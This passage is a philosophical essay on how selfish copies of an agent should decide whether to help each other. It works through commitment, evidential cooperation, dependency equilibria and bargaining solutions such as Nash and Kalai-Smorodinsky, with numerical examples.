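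Suppose such a person can have $100 in 52 weeks or $200 in 53. The first is worth 100/52, or about 1.9, and the second 200/53, or about 3.8, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the $100 is only half a week away, it is worth 100/0.5 = 200, while the $200 is worth 200/1.5, or about 133. Now she wants the smaller sum. Like the egoist before copying, she could have foreseen this change and committed herself in advance.

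Kosoy regards both cases as disagreements between copies of an agent, which exist at different times in one case and at the same time in the other. She grants that this may describe human psychology accurately. But she thinks it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that not doing so is irrational. Rational copies should be able to resolve such a disagreement by internal negotiation and end up as one coherent agent. In her mathematical framework, even agents that care only about their own observations value all their coexisting copies equally.

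Negotiation could work if the copies took turns as the chooser. Over two rounds, each copy would get 1 unit if both kept and 2 units if both gave, so even copies that know their positions would have a reason to agree to give. In a single transfer between such copies, though, the recipient has nothing to offer in return.

The comparison with a single person also relies on ongoing concerns, which selfish copies may lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes patterns of preference that lead people into a series of decisions that serve their large-scale, ongoing concerns very badly. The woman who takes the $100 probably has such concerns and can criticise her choice by them. But if two copies care only about themselves, the chooser has no ongoing concern that keeping would serve badly. Kosoy's view is more convincing as advice to the egoist before copying than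 to the informed chooser. Wei Dai was not persuaded that her approach had solved the problems on his list, and still described most of them as "wide open".

### When nobody made a commitment

The chooser can admit that the egoist would have been wise to bind it, but point out that the egoist didn't. A similar defence comes up in discussions of a case that the philosopher William MacAskill used against functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb if a predictor simulated you and expected you to take the right-hand one. You look and see the bomb. The predictor is almost never wrong, so people who would take the left-hand box even if they saw a bomb in it will almost certainly find it empty and save $100. FDT therefore recommends taking the left-hand box, although in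 this case you will burn to death.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reports that MacAskill considers recommendations of this kind a decisive objection to FDT, and that Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper on FDT, called them "insane". The post proposes that we understand such theories as being about commitment.

An egoist who sees the bomb doesn't know whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she makes it. If she is real, the left-hand box kills her. So she takes the right-hand box, even though before looking she would gladly have bound herself to take the left-hand one. She can argue that her choice is rational because nobody bound her and she cares only about herself. Her argument is hard to answer without showing that something is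 wrong with her goals.

She could adopt UDT from this moment on, with a utility function that counts only people who failed to commit themselves and saw the bomb. This would also lead her to take the right-hand box. But it would freeze her goals, and she might hesitate because the fixed goal could differ in unexpected ways from what she used to mean by "me". She may also have no way to make the change permanent.

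Some philosophers go further and deny that the outcome is any evidence of whether the agent chose well. Their main example is a story by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), which Meacham (2009) discusses at length in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Taking any one piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would take some finite number of pieces and stop.

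Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle: if a decision theory leads to counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against it. By this principle, the egoist's expected loss in the transfer case would be no objection to the chooser's reasoning.

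Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem, and a good result in that problem doesn't excuse a bad result in the original one. He notes that omniscience would be useful too, but we don't excuse a decision theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it. He accepts that a theory is not at fault if no rule could have avoided the bad result without binding, but some rules can. Under one of them, which he calls committal decision theory, an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial credences and utilities. Eve then stops after finitely many pieces without having committed to it beforehand. In the transfer case, a chooser whose initial credences were equal makes the transfer.

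It may seem odd to act on credences one no longer holds, as committal decision theory can require. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory, on which acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. But he also describes a case where following committal decision theory can have bad consequences. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere in a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Under committal decision theory she should go, because the best plan is to go and stay sober, even though she will probably drink.

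Meacham's argument may not apply to copies if becoming a copy changes one's goals. He says we shouldn't expect people who follow a decision theory to approve in advance of the choices they will make after their utilities change. For example, someone who now values happiness but will later value only money has no reason to endorse her later choices, and this is not a defect in the theory she follows. If learning "I am the chooser" gives a copy a new goal, the reversal is not a defect in its decision theory either. But if the copy has kept the same goal and only learned its position, the reversal counts against a theory that recommends keeping.

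A second version of his rule combines the agent's current utilities with what she now thinks her initial credences were. If her current utilities are still the whole function u(w, i), giving scores 1 and keeping scores 0.5. If they are just u(w, 1), the welfare of the copy in Room 1, giving scores 0 and keeping scores 1.

The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a defence of the chooser that doesn't depend on this distinction. His view, time-slice rationality, is that we should judge a person at each moment by the attitudes she has at that moment. The relation between her present and future selves matters no more for rationality than the relation between two different people. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses this view to explain why he doubts that rational agents must stick to their earlier selves' plans. Hedden points out that separate people can predictably bring about a result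 that is bad for all of them without any of them being irrational. In the one-way transfer, the chooser gains by keeping, so the result isn't even bad for both copies. The party whose interests suffer is the egoist before copying, who no longer exists as a separate agent.

This defence seems to me hard to rebut. But it implies that someone who abandons a sensible plan every morning may be rational at every moment, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer Meacham's rule.

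### Copies with no common past

Many of these arguments appeal to what an earlier agent wanted, but copies need not descend from one. In the incubator case, a machine creates two identical people with no earlier self, and two agents in distant places might happen to be exactly alike. If each can read its position on the wall as soon as it wakes, they have never been uncertain about their positions and have no earlier agent's plan to follow.

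Committal decision theory's advice to such copies depends on what "initial credences" means, which Meacham leaves open. If they are the first credences the agent actually had, a chooser that has always known its position keeps. If they are the credences it ought to have had without any evidence, they allow that it could have been in either position. The chooser then gives if they weight the two positions equally, even though it was never actually without evidence.

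Freezing and rewinding differ in a similar way. A copy that freezes its goals on waking already knows which copy it is, so its goals can't include the other copy. If it instead rewinds to before its first observation, its goals do include the other copy, but they would also include strangers, because at that point an agent of Wei Dai's third kind cares about everyone. The argument for unity therefore applies to copies without a common past only in a form that requires something close to general altruism. Someone who wanted these copies to help each other but not everyone else would need to explain why similarity matters.

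For Hedden, it makes no difference whether the copies share a past. If the chooser owes nothing to its own earlier self, it can hardly owe anything to an earlier self it never had.

### The successor that EDT would choose

An evidential reasoner who can redesign herself will not necessarily adopt UDT. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each build a successor, and that each successor can then pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Alice can build a successor that never pays, or one that follows an evidential form of UDT and makes whichever choice would have been best according to Alice's original beliefs. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build an updateless successor too, and she is almost certain that two updateless successors would make the same choice.

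An updateless successor would pay. It takes its own paying as evidence that any updateless successor of Bob's also pays, so it expects −1 + ½(10) = $4 from paying and nothing from refusing. But Alice believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do, so she expects Bob's successor to pay with probability ½ whatever she builds. She builds the successor that never pays, because she expects $5 from it and only $4 from the updateless one.

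Finnveden suspects that this holds generally, as long as the agents can't observe or predict one another. An evidential reasoner wants her successor to help agents whose decisions were correlated with hers when she designed it, but not agents whose decisions are correlated only with the successor's. UDT has no such restriction, because it evaluates the successor's policy by everything that policy would be evidence for, including correlations that Alice's own choice never had.

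The successor can still investigate whom Alice was correlated with and adjust its help accordingly, but it has to leave what Alice actually chose out of the calculation. Once it treats her choice as settled, nobody else's decision can change the probability of that choice, so every correlation appears to be zero.

The two approaches can agree for an egoist who is about to split. Both copies are its successors, and if it cares about them equally, it will design them to give, even without any correlation with outsiders. The timing of this self-modification makes no difference under UDT. Under EDT, the chooser gives if the egoist modified itself before the copying, but a chooser that modifies itself after reading the number on its door will build a successor that keeps.

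Finnveden describes the same danger for agents who aren't copies. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from a deal in which whoever gains it helps the other. Once Alice learns that she has power, she may have no reason to take part. If she can't commit first, it may be best for her not to find out. Finnveden doesn't think designing a successor that avoids this problem would be very hard, but he knows of no neat procedure for doing it.

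Copies without a common past can still design helpful successors if their designs are correlated. In the earlier example with payments of $1 and $10, suppose Alice can build a successor that always pays, and that doing so raises the probability that Bob's successor pays by d. Her expected gain is 10d − 1, which is positive when d is above 0.1. In Finnveden's example d is 0, so she loses $1. If Alice and Bob are exact copies in the same situation, d is close to 1 and she gains about $9.

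## Can similarity between copies replace an agreement?

Two copies that know their positions and never made a commitment may still have evidence about what the other will do. In the two-way gift, each can keep 1 unit or give the other 2. A copy that decides to give has some reason to think the other will give too, because the other reasons in much the same way. But the copies see different numbers on their doors, so they can no longer assume that their decisions are exactly linked.

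Suppose a copy thinks that the other will give with probability a if it gives itself, and with probability b if it keeps. It expects 2a from giving and 1 + 2b from keeping, so giving is better when

2(a − b) > 1.

Let d be a − b, the amount by which one copy's giving raises the probability that the other gives. In general, an evidential reasoner should give if d times what it would receive exceeds what it would lose by giving. In the two-way gift, d must be above 1/2.

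A copy can think the other is likely to give and still expect to do better by keeping. If it puts the probability that the other gives at 0.95 when it gives itself and 0.60 when it keeps, it expects 1.9 from giving and 2.2 from keeping, so it keeps. A more pessimistic copy, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0, expects 1.1 from giving and 1 from keeping, so it gives.

If the two choices match with probability m whatever the copy does, then a = m and b = 1 − m, so d = 2m − 1 and m has to be above 3/4. It isn't enough for a match to be more likely than not, because even two unconnected copies that toss coins match half the time. If instead the other copy is exactly linked with probability s and otherwise decides independently, then d = s, and a copy should give if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be linked.

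The threshold falls if the gift is worth more or if more copies can give. In Oesterheld's donation game, cooperating costs a participant $5, and the nineteen others can send it $2 each. If its cooperating raises each of their probabilities of cooperating by d, it should cooperate when 38d is above 5, so d only has to exceed about 0.13. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a published list of objections and replies, uses this kind of sum to answer people who think their choices are only weak evidence about anyone else's. (The title refers to the proposal that similar agents in distant parts of a very large universe should help each other, because each one's helping is evidence that the others help.)

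### Who has to be able to repay whom

In the one-way transfer, the recipient can't give anything back to the chooser, however strongly the two are correlated. Adding a second pair of copies doesn't change this, because if the chooser in that pair also gives, that pair's recipient gets the 2 units.

A copy has a reason to give only if some other copy can give to it. In a ring of three copies, copy 1 can give to copy 2, copy 2 to copy 3, and copy 3 to copy 1. Copy 1 should give if its giving raises the probability that copy 3 gives by more than 1/2. It doesn't matter what copy 1's choice indicates about copy 2, because copy 2 cannot give to copy 1.

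This distinction matters when evidence runs in only one direction. If Bob already knows what Alice did, his choice gives him no new evidence about hers, although her choice may have given her evidence about his. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's, and concludes that Alice should help Charlie rather than Bob. If everyone helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. Alice's following this rule is evidence that Bob follows it too, and Bob is the one who helps her. If everyone instead helped the person about whom their own choice is evidence, Alice would help Bob, but her choice would be evidence that Bob was helping Charlie rather than her.

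### What counts as the same choice

In the two-way gift, the door numbers hardly matter, because the copy in Room 1 can reason exactly as the copy in Room 2 does, with the numbers swapped, and "give" means the same thing in both rooms. A copy's choice is weaker evidence of what the other does when the two have different options, because each then has to decide which of the other's acts corresponds to its own.

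Finnveden gives an example in *Asymmetric ECL*. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. If Alice pays, should she take this as evidence that Bob will send her $5, $1 or ten cents?

Finnveden's answer is to match the procedures people use to decide, rather than their acts. Roughly, Alice considers everyone who is deciding what to do and looks for a joint policy that assigns an act to each of them. Each person must expect to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing only their own goals, given how much they think their following it raises the probability that others do. The policy should also be Pareto efficient, share the gains fairly and be easy for others to find. The procedure doesn't refer to Alice's particular options, so her decision to follow it could be good evidence that Bob follows it too.

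Suppose Alice and Bob each think that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the policy has Bob send x dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5(5) − x. Both gain if x is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests that the most natural choice is about $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about $0.17.

He also derives a general test for whether any such deal exists. Let d(A) be how much Alice thinks her following the procedure raises the probability that Bob follows it, and let r(A) be how much Alice can give Bob for each dollar it costs her. Define d(B) and r(B) in the same way for Bob. If at least one of them can adjust the size of the gift, both can gain when

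d(A) × d(B) × r(A) × r(B) > 1.

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If each could only transfer money dollar for dollar, the product would never exceed 1, so no deal would be possible.

The test changes when many agents share each goal. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice can make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip, while Bob needs the same resources for either. If each thinks their choice shifts the other's probability of cooperating by only 10 percentage points, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is much too low. But suppose there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and each one's choice shifts the probabilities of those with the same goal by 20 points. Nearly all the paperclips Alice loses by cooperating are now ones that other paperclip makers would have made. Dividing by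 the two correlations of 0.2 gives 0.06/(0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so a deal is possible. Selfish copies can't use this version of the test because they don't care about other copies' losses. Each compares only its own loss with what it expects to receive.

Finnveden lists several problems with his proposal. It is easiest to defend if everyone knows what everyone else believes, and he is unsure whether it still works when people make wild guesses about each other's beliefs. It is also unclear whether following a rough version of the procedure is evidence that more sophisticated agents follow a better one. And people have more than two options, since they could look for a procedure that favours them more. Copies have less to gain from looking than most people do. If Bob looks for the deal that suits him best, he should expect a copy of himself in Alice's position to do the same. Bob would settle on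 sending slightly more than $2 and Alice would settle on receiving slightly less than $2.50, so neither could count on the other to carry out the same deal.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* similarly suggests that people with very different options can all commit to doing their best for the combined values of those they cooperate with. It doesn't matter that this commitment later leads them to do different things, as long as it is a natural one, they are able to make it, and they are in similar situations when they consider it. The list also mentions unpublished work according to which the differences in people's options are serious enough to make the whole idea irrelevant.

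A reader objected that intending to help others is not the same as making one's future self help them. When the future self acts, it already knows what it intended. Its act is evidence about what others do when they face a similar concrete choice, but no longer about whether they made the commitment. So for informed copies, a resolution that doesn't bind them can't replace the giving condition. When Alice decides whether to pay, she still has to ask whether her paying makes it likely enough that Bob sends his $2.33.

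### Equilibria in which choices are evidence

Mutual giving is not a Nash equilibrium of the two-way gift, because either copy would gain by keeping instead of giving. In a recent paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn and Radzvilas trace this to Nash equilibrium's built-in assumption that the players' choices don't affect each other and so aren't evidence about each other. In an earlier paper of the same title, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007) drops this assumption to show that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational.

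A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the combined choices of all the players. In it, every choice that a player makes with positive probability has to satisfy

E(payoff | this choice) ≥ E(payoff | any other choice),

where each side uses the probabilities of the others' choices given that choice. We can't calculate these probabilities for a choice that has probability zero. The full definition therefore takes a series of distributions in which every choice has some positive probability and which come closer and closer to the equilibrium, and compares the values that the expected payoffs approach.

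Suppose that either both copies give, with probability 1 − ε, or both keep, with probability ε. Each copy can then be sure that the other does the same as it does, so it expects 2 if it gives and 1 if it keeps. This holds however small ε is, so "both give" is a dependency equilibrium. "Both keep" is also one, because it is a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

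The shared coin toss in the prize case also correlated the copies' choices, but a copy that considered breaking the rule took the other's choice as fixed. In a dependency equilibrium, a copy that considers choosing differently revises its beliefs about what the other does.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends a theorem that Spohn proved for two players to any number of players, who may be unsure of each other's values and circumstances. Under the extended theorem, a deterministic combination of policies is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium. The proof constructs beliefs under which everyone almost certainly follows the proposed policies, but any player's departure from them is evidence that the others are playing the Nash equilibrium. A player who departs therefore expects no more than their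 Nash equilibrium payoff, which is no better than what the proposed policies give them.

To see how many compromises this allows, suppose each copy in the two-way gift can give any number of quarters of its unit. A copy that gives g loses g, and the other copy receives 2g. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to give nothing, which leaves each with 1. The table lists some of the other possibilities.

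| Share copy 1 gives | Share copy 2 gives | Copy 1's payoff | Copy 2's payoff | Dependency equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 2.75 | No |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |

Of the 25 deterministic combinations, 13 give each copy at least 1, and all 13 are dependency equilibria. The other 12 are not, since a copy can always get at least 1 by giving nothing, whatever that indicates about what the other copy will do. Some of the 13 are very unequal, and some are wasteful, such as both copies giving half when both would prefer that they each give everything. So correlation makes many compromises possible but doesn't select one, and the copies need another way to choose, such as a bargaining solution.

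In the one-way transfer, giving is not a dependency equilibrium, because the chooser gets 0 if it gives and 1 if it keeps, whatever it believes.

The theorem also gives the copies no reason to hold the beliefs that support a given compromise. Copy 1 can rationally give everything for half of copy 2's unit if it thinks holding back a quarter would get it nothing in return. If it thinks copy 2 would give half in any case, it should keep everything. Treutlein notes that a dependency equilibrium requires all players to share beliefs about how their choices are connected, and considers this too strong an assumption unless something forces them to agree. He also proves that if the beliefs in the series contain no correlation, only Nash equilibria remain. The copies therefore have to establish separately that their choices are good evidence about each other.

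### Are the right agents correlated?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that an agent's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. If so, an agent may lose more by cooperating than it gains.

We can use one of Treutlein's examples to measure this effect. There are two kinds of player with different values. Each player can either cooperate, which produces 2 units for each kind, or produce 3 units for its own kind only. Any other player is equally likely to be of either kind, and players of the same kind always choose alike. With ten other players, about five share your values. If you cooperate, so do those five, and your kind loses 1 unit from each of the six of you, or 6 in total. The five players of the other kind would give your kind 10 units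 if they cooperated, so cooperating is worthwhile only if your choice raises the probability that they do by more than 0.6. With just one other player, your kind loses 1.5 units on average if you cooperate and gains at most 1, so even perfect correlation is not enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

Selfish copies avoid part of this problem because other copies' losses don't count against their own goals. But they may face a similar one. If there are many pairs of copies, each with one copy in Room 1 and one in Room 2, a copy in Room 1 probably decides most like the copies in the other Room 1s, which can't give it anything.

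Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that correlation is also fragile. (He wrote the piece in 2023 and later published it with a warning that he no longer agreed with all of it.) He thinks two agents make correlated decisions only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have received compatible evidence. A person may draw different conclusions from the same fact depending on her mood or on who tells her, so if two versions of her hear it on different days and in different ways, their decisions may not be correlated at all. He concludes that the agents we are correlated with probably either share our values or have values we can't predict, and that until we know more we should act as we would have anyway.

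His argument is directed at people who hope to cooperate with unknown beings in distant places, and much of it favours copies. He thinks correlation is far more likely to come from a common origin than from coincidence, and two copies of one agent have a common origin. Each also knows what the other wants, because they have the same function u(w, i). Sharing this function makes correlation likely, but they still want different outcomes, which makes a trade worthwhile. His point about evidence still applies to them, though. Copies start out with the same decision theory and the same way of processing information, but they begin to receive different evidence as soon as they wake up. If small differences matter as much as he thinks, the case for giving is strongest immediately after the copying and weakens from then on.

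Thinking about the correlation may also weaken it. A reader of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* pointed out that if you know you resemble someone who has never considered this argument, considering it may itself make you different from them. The decisions have to remain correlated after each side has taken the correlation into account. Two recent copies can usually expect this, since whatever leads one to the argument will probably lead the other to it too.

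### Are correlations a matter of opinion?

There may also be no fact about how large d is. It is the difference between two predictions, one about what the other copy does if I give and one about what it does if I keep. I will do only one of these, so experience can test only one of the predictions.

Suppose one kind of agent thinks its copy will give with probability 0.9 if it gives and 0.1 if it keeps, so d is 0.8. Another kind thinks the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, so d is 0.1. Two copies of the first kind both give and two copies of the second kind both keep, so every agent sees its copy do what it expected. The second pair never learns what would have happened if it had taken the other view. The beliefs are self-confirming, like Armstrong's linkings, and both pairs predict what actually happens equally well.

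Agents of different kinds can miss beneficial deals for this reason. Alice might decide not to commit to cooperating because she predicts that Bob would react badly, and neither would find out that he would have reciprocated. An agent could experiment by occasionally giving at random, but this might disrupt an arrangement that was already working. What the other copy does when the agent gives at random may also be a poor guide to what it does when the agent gives after deliberation.

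Defenders of evidential reasoning accept part of this. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who says that EDT relies on an agent's own conditional credences, not on observed frequencies. But some credences are better supported than others. For two exactly linked copies, a value of 0.1 for d would be a mistake. The range of defensible values widens as the copies differ more. It is narrow for two copies that see different door numbers but have mirror-image options, and wide when one copy can pay $1 and the other can transfer any amount.

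### If evidential reasoning is only probably right

A causal reasoner will reject the giving condition even when d is certain to be 1, because keeping is better by 1 whatever the other copy does. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies with a case from Ahmed in which the same reasoning looks much less attractive. You must take one of two bets on a proposition P. The first wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. So the first bet pays $9 more either way. But P is true exactly when earlier events have already determined that you will take the second bet. Anyone who takes the first bet therefore loses $1, and anyone who takes the second wins $1. Ahmed thinks CDT has to recommend the first bet and that taking it is clearly irrational. Some philosophers dispute whether this is a genuine decision problem, since P is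 about the choice the agent is making.

The list also gives an argument for people who remain undecided, which it credits to William MacAskill and his co-authors. On their view, someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should weigh what is at stake according to each theory by how likely that theory is to be right. Let e be a copy's credence in EDT and 1 − e its credence in CDT. If giving costs c and the others could provide a benefit of B, then giving is worth dB − c according to EDT and −c according to CDT. The weighted sum is

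e(dB − c) − (1 − e)c = edB − c,

so doubt about EDT has the same effect as a weaker correlation. A copy that is only 20% confident in EDT and thinks d is 0.9 has an ed of 0.18. In the two-way gift it expects 0.36 in return for 1 unit, so it keeps. In Oesterheld's donation game it expects $6.84 in return for $5, so it cooperates.

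## Which compromise would the bargaining solutions choose?

Copies willing to cooperate still have to settle the terms. In the two-way gift with divisible units, suitable beliefs could support thirteen combinations of gifts, some of which left one copy with all the gain. Game theorists call choosing among such outcomes a bargaining problem. Each problem has a feasible set (every combination of payoffs the parties can bring about together, including by tossing coins) and a disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one combination of payoffs in every such problem.

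Such a rule can be useful even when the parties can't communicate. Treutlein applies the model to agents in this position because they too must single out one compromise.

### Dividing ten units

Suppose two copies can share ten units of fuel. Copy 1 gets a payoff of 1 per unit. Copy 2 is in a colder room and gets 3 per unit, but its stove can burn at most six units. Both copies have the same utility function u(w, i), and their payoffs differ only because their rooms differ. If they don't agree on a division, neither gets any fuel, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

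If copy 2 gets y units, where y is at most six, the payoffs are

(10 − y, 3y).

Giving copy 2 more than six units would waste fuel, so the efficient divisions run from (10, 0) to (4, 18). Between them, copy 2 gains 3 for every 1 that copy 1 gives up.

The simplest rule is to maximise the sum of the payoffs with equal weights. The sum is (10 − y) + 3y = 10 + 2y, which grows with y, so copy 2 gets as much as it can burn and the payoffs are (4, 18).

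The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is

(10 − y) × 3y = 30y − 3y².

It is highest at y = 5, where it equals 75, and the payoffs are (5, 15).

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain. Copy 1 could gain at most 10 and copy 2 could gain at most 18. If each gets a fraction t of its maximum, copy 1 needs 10t units of fuel and copy 2 needs 6t. So 16t = 10, which gives t = 0.625 and payoffs of (6.25, 11.25).

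Finally, the copies could insist on equal gains. Then 10 − y = 3y, so copy 2 gets 2.5 units and each copy gains 7.5.

| Rule | Fuel for copy 2 | Copy 1's payoff | Copy 2's payoff | Value to an agent equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 6 | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3.75 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| Equal gains | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

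Copy 1 prefers the rules lower in the table and copy 2 prefers the higher ones, so copies that know their positions could argue about the rule just as they argue about the fuel. Bargaining theorists try to resolve this disagreement by defending rules with axioms, which are general conditions on how a rule should behave across all bargaining problems.

### The axioms behind the rules

All four rules are symmetric, meaning that parties who swap places also swap payoffs. They are also all efficient in this example, though equal gains can be wasteful in other cases. If copy 2's stove burned only two units, copy 2 could gain no more than 6, and copy 1 would also have to stop at 6, leaving two units unused.

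A further axiom, scale invariance, requires the division to stay the same if we multiply one party's utilities by a positive number, because the rescaled utilities still represent the same choices between gambles. Of the four rules, only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions satisfy this axiom. If copy 2 gained 0.9 per unit instead of 3, maximizing the sum of utilities would give all the fuel to copy 1, while the Nash solution would still give each copy five units.

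Under Nash's remaining axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule's choice should not change if options it did not choose become unavailable. Only his solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The fuel case illustrates the argument. If we divide copy 2's utilities by 3, each copy gains 1 per unit of fuel. If copy 2's stove could also burn all ten units, the problem would be symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency would give each copy five units. The real stove only rules out divisions that give copy 2 more than six units, and the rule did not choose any of those, so each copy still gets five. Multiplying copy 2's utilities by 3 to restore the original scale gives (5, 15).

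For problems with many parties, Treutlein finds another axiom appealing, from the economist Terje Lensberg. If we fix some parties' payoffs as the rule prescribes and let the others renegotiate what remains, the others should arrive at the payoffs they already had. This axiom can replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives and leads to the same solution.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that a party can do worse under the Nash solution because its options have improved. Suppose the copies find a generator that makes (8, 12) possible, and all the old divisions remain available. The product for this outcome is 96, so the Nash solution moves there from (5, 15). Copy 2 loses 3, although its best possible payoff is still 18. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces the independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom that excludes such losses. The copies can toss a weighted coin between (8,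 12) and (4, 18) to get expected payoffs of about (7.3, 13.1), which give each the same fraction of its maximum. Both then do better than they did under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution before they found the generator.

Treutlein rejects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution's idea of fairness, that a party with a better best option should get more from the bargain. He thinks fairness between two parties means splitting the gains equally or according to power, and that an equal split makes sense only when the parties have a common currency, such as money, that is worth the same to both. The equal-gains rule requires comparing the parties' gains in this way. But under that rule new options never hurt anyone, even if they raise only one party's maximum, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't guarantee.

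### Why the agent before copying prefers the sum

An agent that is equally likely to become either copy values each division at half the sum of the two payoffs. It expects 11 from the equal-weight sum, 10 from the Nash solution, 8.75 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and 7.5 from equal gains. Moving from equal gains to the equal-weight sum lowers copy 1's payoff by 3.5 and raises copy 2's by 10.5, so the move is attractive to an agent with an even chance of being either.

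The sum always ranks first by this standard, for the same reason that copies who don't know their positions favour the highest average. The ranking of the other solutions can change. With the generator, the Nash solution is still worth 10 to the agent before copying, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is worth about 10.2.

The economist John Harsanyi used this reasoning in ethics in 1953, when he imagined an impartial observer who compares social arrangements as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. If she maximises expected utility, she prefers the arrangement with the highest average utility. A common objection is that her ignorance is imaginary, because a millionaire who supports a policy knows he isn't a beggar. The argument fits copies better, because two copies that haven't yet read their door numbers really are in the observer's position.

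Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. Suppose a group has preferences of its own between gambles, and these obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that whenever every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, so does the group. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. (Oesterheld notes that Harsanyi's proof contained an error, but that others have since found correct proofs.)

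The theorem shows that ranking gambles by the Nash product conflicts with maximising expected utility. Suppose copy 2's stove could burn all ten units. Giving everything to copy 1 then leads to payoffs of (10, 0), and giving everything to copy 2 leads to (0, 30), so the product is 0 in both cases. But a fair coin toss between them gives the copies expected payoffs of 5 and 15, whose product is 75. A group that ranked gambles by this product would prefer the toss to both of its possible results. An agent that maximises expected utility can't have this preference, because it values a fair toss exactly halfway between the two results.

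Many people would defend the toss because it gives both copies a chance. But once the coin has landed, one copy has nothing, so a group that applies the product again will want another toss, whatever the result. To stop, it has to count a chance that the losing copy no longer has. Two separate parties don't need a group preference, so they can avoid this problem by agreeing to abide by the first toss.

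Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving copy 1 a weight of 1 and copy 2 a weight of 0 satisfies its conditions, although that is hardly a compromise. The equal weights come from assuming that the observer is equally likely to be anyone.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also arrives at weighted averages, but from a different argument. He asks how a person should decide when her values will change, and treats her selves at different times as a group whose members have different utilities. He argues that the group's utilities should be no further from the members' than necessary. Suppose three friends assign utilities to an evening at the cinema and an evening of darts: (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). If the group's utilities were (6, 1), they would be further from every friend's utilities than (6, 4) is. Pettigrew proves that there is always an alternative closer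 to every member's utilities unless the group's utilities are a weighted average of the members', in which case there is never one.

This is a good argument if the aim is to represent a divided group faithfully. It is weaker for bargaining parties, because Copy 1 wants fuel and may not care how closely the group's utility function resembles its own.

### Can copies compare their utilities?

A weight means little unless we know the scale of the utilities it applies to. Giving copy 2 a weight of 1 and a utility of 3 per unit has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3 and a utility of 1 per unit. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains that critics of Harsanyi's theorem have therefore called its weights meaningless. It shows that the weights can often be separated from the utilities, but only by departing from expected utility theory.

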